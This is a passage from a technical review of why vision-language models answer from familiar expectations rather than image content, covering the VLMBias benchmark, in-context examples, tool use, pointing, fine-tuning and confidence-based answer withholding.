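One cause could be how the encoder divides a picture into patches. A shift of two pixels changes which part of a butterfly falls into which patch, and rescaling changes the fine detail within each patch. Wani and colleagues propose a similar explanation, that rotations and rescaling disturb how the model combines coarse and fine detail. In support, they show that random noise changes about half of the answers whether it affects coarse detail, fine detail or both. This does not establish that rotations work the same way. It is also hard to reconcile with their other test, in which random noise changed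 only 2.9% of the answers. They call their study diagnostic and do not claim to have found the cause. Shifting pictures by exactly one patch would test the role of patch boundaries, because the contents of most patches would move to the next patch intact.

Another possibility is that models recognise objects by their familiar appearance and have a poor grasp of shape. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if one picture could be a rotated version of another. GPT-5.2 recognised 99% of the rotated photographs, 85% of the sketches and 70% of the handwritten characters from 50 scripts. Yet it recognised only 53% of rotated letters in Times New Roman. Those letters must be among the most familiar shapes in its training data, so familiarity is at best part of the explanation. Recognising a rotation is also a different task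 from giving the same answer when an image is rotated.

Researchers have tested two explanations more directly, but only for distracting content, not for shifts or rotations. The comparison of instructions, random text and empty boxes shows that models respond to the meaning of words in a picture. *Back to the Question* (2026) blocks different paths inside the model to trace how irrelevant extra pictures interfere with an answer. Keeping information about those pictures out of the vectors of the question's words repaired significantly more errors than limiting the exchange of information between pictures. Because cutting this path repaired errors, the result is causal evidence that the vectors of the question's words carry the distraction.

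## What makes a model rely more on the image?

Large VLMs rely more on an image when the prompt contains solved examples of the task, but instructions to look carefully barely help. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, gave Qwen3-VL-235B 16 pictures with questions and correct answers before the test picture. Its accuracy rose by 27.2 percentage points on counterfactual images and by 2.9 points on ordinary ones. Vo and colleagues told five commercial models to answer only from what was visible, and accuracy on the edited pictures in VLMBias rose by 1.87 points.

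The result on ordinary images matters as much as the gain on edited ones, because a model could count the legs correctly on every five-legged dog just by adding one to the usual number.

Decision margins show when it is enough to weaken an expectation. In the invented example used earlier, the margin of "5" over "4" is −4.59 for the ordinary dog and −0.92 for the five-legged one. Suppose an intervention makes unusual counts seem more likely and so adds the same amount $b$ to both margins. The model answers both pictures correctly if:

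$$-4.59+b<0<-0.92+b \quad\Rightarrow\quad 0.92<b<4.59$$

The width of this range, 3.67, equals the effect of the extra leg on the margin. If a picture has a large effect, weakening the model's expectation can make it right about both dogs. If the effect is small, almost any shift that corrects the model's answers on edited pictures will make it wrong about the ordinary ones. Zhou and colleagues measured an average effect of only 0.301 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, so a model like that needs an intervention that gives the picture more influence.

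### Instructions

Vo and colleagues tried several ways of helping models with VLMBias. The table shows accuracy on edited pictures only.

| Help given | Models | Pictures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use only what is visible | Five commercial models | All subjects | 17.1% | 18.9% |
| Request to double-check the answer | Five commercial models | All subjects | 17.1% | 19.8% |
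| Instruction to locate each leg, then count | Five commercial models | Animals | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| Tools for cropping and zooming | o4-mini | All subjects, largest size | 23.2% | 25.1% |
| Two solved examples | o4-mini | Animals | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Two solved examples | GPT-4.1 | Animals | 9.5% | 25.3% |

None of the three instructions mentioned that the picture might be unusual. A model that has already identified the animal as a normal dog can still report four legs after double-checking. Mayer and colleagues' warning about rare anatomy helped most models more than these instructions did, probably because it led the models to treat unusual anatomy as more likely.

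A direct comparison did not help either. Vo and colleagues put each ordinary animal next to its edited version and asked whether the two had the same number of legs. The models correctly answered "no" only 12% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, so they evidently had a strong tendency to answer "yes". Since "no" was always correct, the test can't distinguish a failure to detect the extra leg from a general bias toward "yes".

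### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. On a subset of the questions, Vo and colleagues found that accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then fell. The bias rate kept falling, so the longest reasoning came with fewer expected answers but more errors of other kinds.

The curve is hard to interpret because the models themselves determined how long they reasoned. They may have reasoned longest on the questions that were hardest for them, in which case accuracy would fall at the end of the curve even if the extra reasoning did no harm. Accuracy also varied by subject. The three reasoning models in the main test scored 27% to 44% on chess pieces, compared with 9% for the two other models, but less than 1% on animals. If questions about chess pieces led to longer reasoning than questions about logos, the curve would partly reflect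 the difference between those subjects.

Switching reasoning on and off for the same questions avoids this problem. Wang and colleagues did this on their own tests, and the reasoning and standard versions of Qwen3-VL performed about equally well. Reasoning helped the small version of Gemma 4 but did not consistently help the 31-billion-parameter version. They capped these runs at 1,024 tokens, so the results are weak evidence about very long reasoning.

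More time does help people. Vo and colleagues showed 78 participants pictures of edited and ordinary animals for 0.2 to 2 seconds. At 0.2 seconds, participants counted the legs of the edited animals correctly 50% of the time and gave the usual number 34% of the time. At 2 seconds, these figures were 94% and 5%. Half of the pictures in each session were edited, so participants may have learned to expect odd animals. Still, looking for longer lets people take in more of the picture, while a model works from the same visual tokens however long it reasons.

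### Tools and pointing

Tools can give a model new visual information, because a crop or an enlargement goes through the encoder again. Vo and colleagues compared o4-mini without tools to the version in ChatGPT, which could run Python code to crop and zoom. On the same pictures, the version with tools scored 1.9 points higher, though it used them on only 29.66% of the questions.

Vo and colleagues conclude that tools are highly effective but that the model uses them too rarely. When it did use them, it was right 51.59% of the time, 26.51 points above its overall average. But o4-mini decided when to use tools, and it may have chosen questions on which it would have done well anyway. If tools had no effect on the other questions, a total gain of 1.9 points implies a much smaller effect where the model used them:

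$$\frac{1.9}{0.2966}\approx 6.4\text{ points}$$

Even this figure is uncertain, since ChatGPT may differ from the programming interface in other ways.

The results on animal questions are also evidence against rare tool use being the main problem. The model used tools on 40% of those questions, more than average, but answered only 8% correctly and gave the usual number of legs for 79%. A closer view seems to help little if the model still interprets it expecting the usual number.

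Molmo and Moondream-2B, which are trained to point at objects, averaged 36% accuracy on VLMBias, about twice the average of the commercial models, although Moondream-2B has only 2 billion parameters. Molmo, a family of open models, can mark the position of each object before giving a count. Moondream-2B has a counting function that returns only a list of positions, and Vo and colleagues used the length of the list as the answer.

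Moondream was right about 74% of the edited animals, although a tendency to mark one leg too many would raise that score. On the flags, where some edits removed a star or stripe, Moondream scored 55% and the smaller Molmo model scored 60%, compared with 9% for the commercial models.

Pointing itself probably caused much of Molmo's success. The two Molmo models pointed on 39% of the questions worded like "How many legs does this animal have?" and on 63% of those worded like "Count the legs of this animal". Their accuracy rose from 29% to 45%. The same rewording added only about 1 point for the commercial models, so it does not seem to make the questions much easier. If it helped Molmo only by triggering pointing, then:

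$$\frac{45.29-29.49}{63.18-38.87}\approx 0.65$$

In other words, for every 100 additional questions on which Molmo pointed, it gained about 65 correct answers.

Telling the commercial models to locate the legs barely helped, so training a model to point must help in a way that the instruction does not. Listing positions may tie the count to particular places in the picture, which makes it harder for the model to recall a familiar number instead. The benefit is limited to things a model can point at. Moondream scored 2% on the rows and columns of game boards and zero on the patterned grids.

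### Solved examples in the prompt

Wang and colleagues used in-context learning, in which the prompt includes solved examples and the model's weights stay the same. They reasoned that if adding examples corrects an error, the model must already have had the necessary visual skill.

Their benchmark has five tasks: counting an animal's legs, naming its colour, naming the shape of a road sign, judging which way an object faces, and judging where one object is relative to another. Each task includes ordinary and counterfactual images. An image generator produced or redrew the ordinary images too, so that traces of artificial generation would not reveal which answer was right. Two people labelled each image without knowing the intended answer, and the team kept only images for which both chose that answer. This check removed 426 of the 936 candidate counterfactual images.

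Wang and colleagues balanced the examples so that each possible answer appeared about equally often, and they mixed ordinary and counterfactual images as evenly as the available images allowed. A model therefore could not improve by learning that one answer was especially common or that the picture was always odd. They tested each question with ten different sets of examples, none of which included the test picture.

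The table shows how 16 examples changed the accuracy of four Qwen3-VL models, in percentage points. The last column is for ordinary images, and the others are for counterfactual ones.

| Task | 4B | 8B | 32B | 235B | 235B, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of legs | +11.0 | +8.6 | +32.6 | +29.4 | −6.3 |
| Colour of an animal | +0.3 | +6.7 | +15.3 | +18.9 | +2.3 |
| Shape of a road sign | +2.3 | +4.8 | +12.3 | +15.6 | +0.2 |
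| Direction an object faces | +8.5 | −11.5 | +21.0 | +39.8 | +3.0 |
| Position of one object relative to another | +1.2 | −3.4 | +5.2 | +12.3 | +2.9 |

The two large models improved mainly on counterfactual images. If the examples had taught only the answer format, the models should have improved on ordinary images too. They had less room to improve on ordinary images, but the 32B model started at 87% on them and did not improve.

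The largest gain was on the direction task, but it is also the hardest to interpret. All of the counterfactual images in that task show objects facing up or down, and none of the ordinary ones do. The examples may therefore have helped partly by showing that "up" and "down" could be correct, although the question already listed them as options.

Small models gained less, and some got worse. Across five families, models with about 4 billion parameters changed by −4.9 to +6.0 points on the whole leg-counting task. Wang and colleagues also shuffled the answers in 32 examples of simple tasks with plain shapes. Qwen3-VL-235B fell from 81.1% to 57.5%, but the 2B version barely changed, from 63.7% to 63.4%. The 2B model apparently made little use of the link between the example pictures and their answers, so correct examples could not help it much either.

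### Do the examples make models look?

Solved examples could work by making unusual answers seem more likely. Wang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-VL-32B by changing the content of the 16 examples. The table gives accuracy on the leg-counting task, with ordinary and counterfactual animals combined.

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 32.1% |
| Animals with their leg counts | 54.4% |
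| The same questions and answers, with blank pictures | 28.4% |
| Plain shapes with their counts | 43.5% |
| Animals with their colours | 34.6% |
| Road signs with their shapes | 25.2% |

A model trained on blank pictures could still learn from the answers that counts such as one, three and five were common, but this did not help. The blank pictures may also have taught the model that the answers had nothing to do with the images, so this control is slightly unfair. Training on shapes avoids that problem. The shapes contain no information about unusual animals, but they produced about half of the full gain, which suggests that much of the benefit came from learning that the task was to count what was visible.

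With examples, Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy rose from 4% to about 36% on the counterfactual animals and fell by 7 points on the ordinary ones. Guessing unusual numbers could not explain this gain without a much larger loss on the ordinary animals. The possible counts ran from one to five, so a model that always avoided the typical count and guessed among the other four would get about a quarter of the counterfactual animals right and none of the ordinary ones. The 7-point loss suggests that the examples did make the model somewhat more likely to give unusual answers, but the effect was small compared with the gain.

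The counting figures are not fully consistent. Wang and colleagues list 90 ordinary and 110 counterfactual animals, so a gain of 32.6 points on the counterfactual animals and a loss of 7.0 on the ordinary ones would raise overall accuracy by about 15 points, but they report 20.7. The figures would match if 140 of the 200 pictures were counterfactual. Overall accuracy clearly rose, but the exact size of the gain is less certain.

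A second experiment weakened the expectation without giving the model any examples. Wang and colleagues translated each visual token's vector into words. For a three-legged peacock, some tokens translate to "peacock" and others to "leg". They then blocked the model from using the "peacock" tokens as it answered. Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy at counting legs rose from 32.1% to 46.3%, while blocking the same number of other tokens lowered it to 28.2%. Gemma 4 31B showed the same pattern, with accuracy rising from 40.9% to 58.8%.

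This fits the effect of removing the background in VLMBias, and it is more precise because the picture stays the same. Recognising the animal evidently causes some of the errors. But blocking these tokens helped less than 16 examples did on this task, so the examples probably did more than weaken the expectation. The models' attention also supports this, since with examples, all four models that Wang and colleagues examined gave less weight to tokens like "peacock" and more to tokens like "leg".

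The examples remained effective when the prompt stated the expectation. Adding a sentence such as "Dogs typically have 4 legs" before the question lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-32B from 33.0% to 28.9%. With 16 examples, the model reached 51.0% with the added sentence and 53.7% without it.

Examples could not teach the model a skill it lacked. Wang and colleagues tested counting with 8 to 16 plain shapes, a task with no familiar answer. Examples helped with some counts and hurt with others, including 10 and 15. On the leg-counting task, Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy depended heavily on which examples it saw. The standard deviation across the ten sets was 14.6 points, so an unlucky choice could remove much of the benefit.

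### Why did examples seem to fail on VLMBias?

Solved examples had mixed effects in tests by Vo and colleagues. Two examples, one of a four-legged animal and one of a five-legged animal, raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on edited animals by 15.75 points but o4-mini's by only 1.66. Vo and colleagues nonetheless report that solved examples do not help, which seems to contradict the results above.

Wang and colleagues argue that the earlier test used too few examples and too narrow a range of answers. This may partly explain the result, but it cannot explain the difference between o4-mini and GPT-4.1, which received the same kind of examples. o4-mini's written replies sometimes contradicted the labels that gave the example animals five legs. Adding a statement that the labels had been verified made almost no difference.

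The pictures may also have been harder. Of the 91 animals in VLMBias, 68 have five legs. Wang and colleagues found that examples helped less with four- and five-legged counterfactual animals than with those that had fewer legs.

Even with 16 balanced examples, some models improve much more than others. On the whole leg-counting task, Gemma 4 31B gained 34.4 points and Qwen3-VL-32B gained 20.7, but InternVL3.5-38B gained only 0.6 and Qwen2.5-VL-32B only 1.0. Given this range, o4-mini's tiny gain is not surprising, and the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Testing o4-mini and GPT-4.1 with 16 balanced examples would show how much the number and variety of examples matter.

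Vo and colleagues also added a hint that the animal in the question had an unusual number of legs. With the hint, o4-mini gave the usual number only 13% of the time, down from 97%, but it was right only 8% of the time, so most of its answers were neither the usual number nor the correct one. GPT-4.1 was right 61% of the time, but this is weak evidence that it counted the legs, because every edited animal had exactly one extra leg, as did the unusual animal in the examples. Adding one to the normal number would always have given the right answer.

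### Training on edited pictures

Prompts with solved examples can exceed 100,000 tokens when they include 16 or 32 pictures. Training could build the same behaviour into the model instead. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the decoder of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on VLMBias pairs, its score rose from 11.6% to 65.2%, a much larger gain than models of that size made from examples in the prompt.

The model may have learned to use the image, or it may have learned a new default answer for these subjects. The paired design makes the simplest new default, always adding one leg, less likely. Each question appears with both an ordinary and an edited picture, so a model that did this would be wrong on about half of its training pictures.

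But the 65.2% figure is weak evidence of how the trained model handles ordinary pictures. Before training, the model answered most ordinary pictures correctly in the paired tests but only 11.6% of the pictures in this analysis, so nearly all of the latter were probably edited. Testing the trained model on ordinary pictures would show whether training made it less accurate on them.

The decision margin is a more direct check. If training made the model rely more on the picture, the same edits should move the margin much further than they did before. If training mainly changed what the model expects, the margins for ordinary and edited pictures should both have shifted, but the difference between them should still be small.

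Even a large difference could come from memorising the training pictures, so the trained model should also be tested on new subjects and new kinds of edit. A demanding test would be to train the model on animals with an extra leg and then show it flags with a missing stripe. Improvement on the flags would suggest that it had learned to count what it sees, rather than just facts about odd animals.

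### Withholding doubtful answers

When a model can't be made to rely on the image, its users might still withhold the answers most likely to be wrong. On VLMBias, the model's own confidence is a very poor guide to which answers those are. Vo and colleagues ran o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet five times on every question and asked for their confidence. The models were right 18% of the time, while their average stated confidence was 91%.

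Asking the same question repeatedly does not expose the errors either. When each question was asked five times, an average of 93% of the replies matched the most common one. At least one of the five replies was correct for only 27% of the questions.

The Visual Sensitivity Index could catch some of these cases, but in Zhang's experiments it was a poor guide by itself, and confidence was more often better. The two might work better combined in a rule that withholds an answer when the model is confident but blurring the relevant region barely changes its probabilities.

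Zhang's figures for confident errors give a rough estimate of how well such a rule would work. If it withheld all the answers with above-median confidence in the least sensitive fifth of HallusionBench items, at least a quarter of the withheld answers would be wrong for most models. On POPE, that minimum would be only 5% to 15%, so the rule could withhold many correct answers for each wrong one. It would also require a second run of the model and a detector to find the right region. The detector is least reliable on the charts and diagrams where the rule looks most useful.
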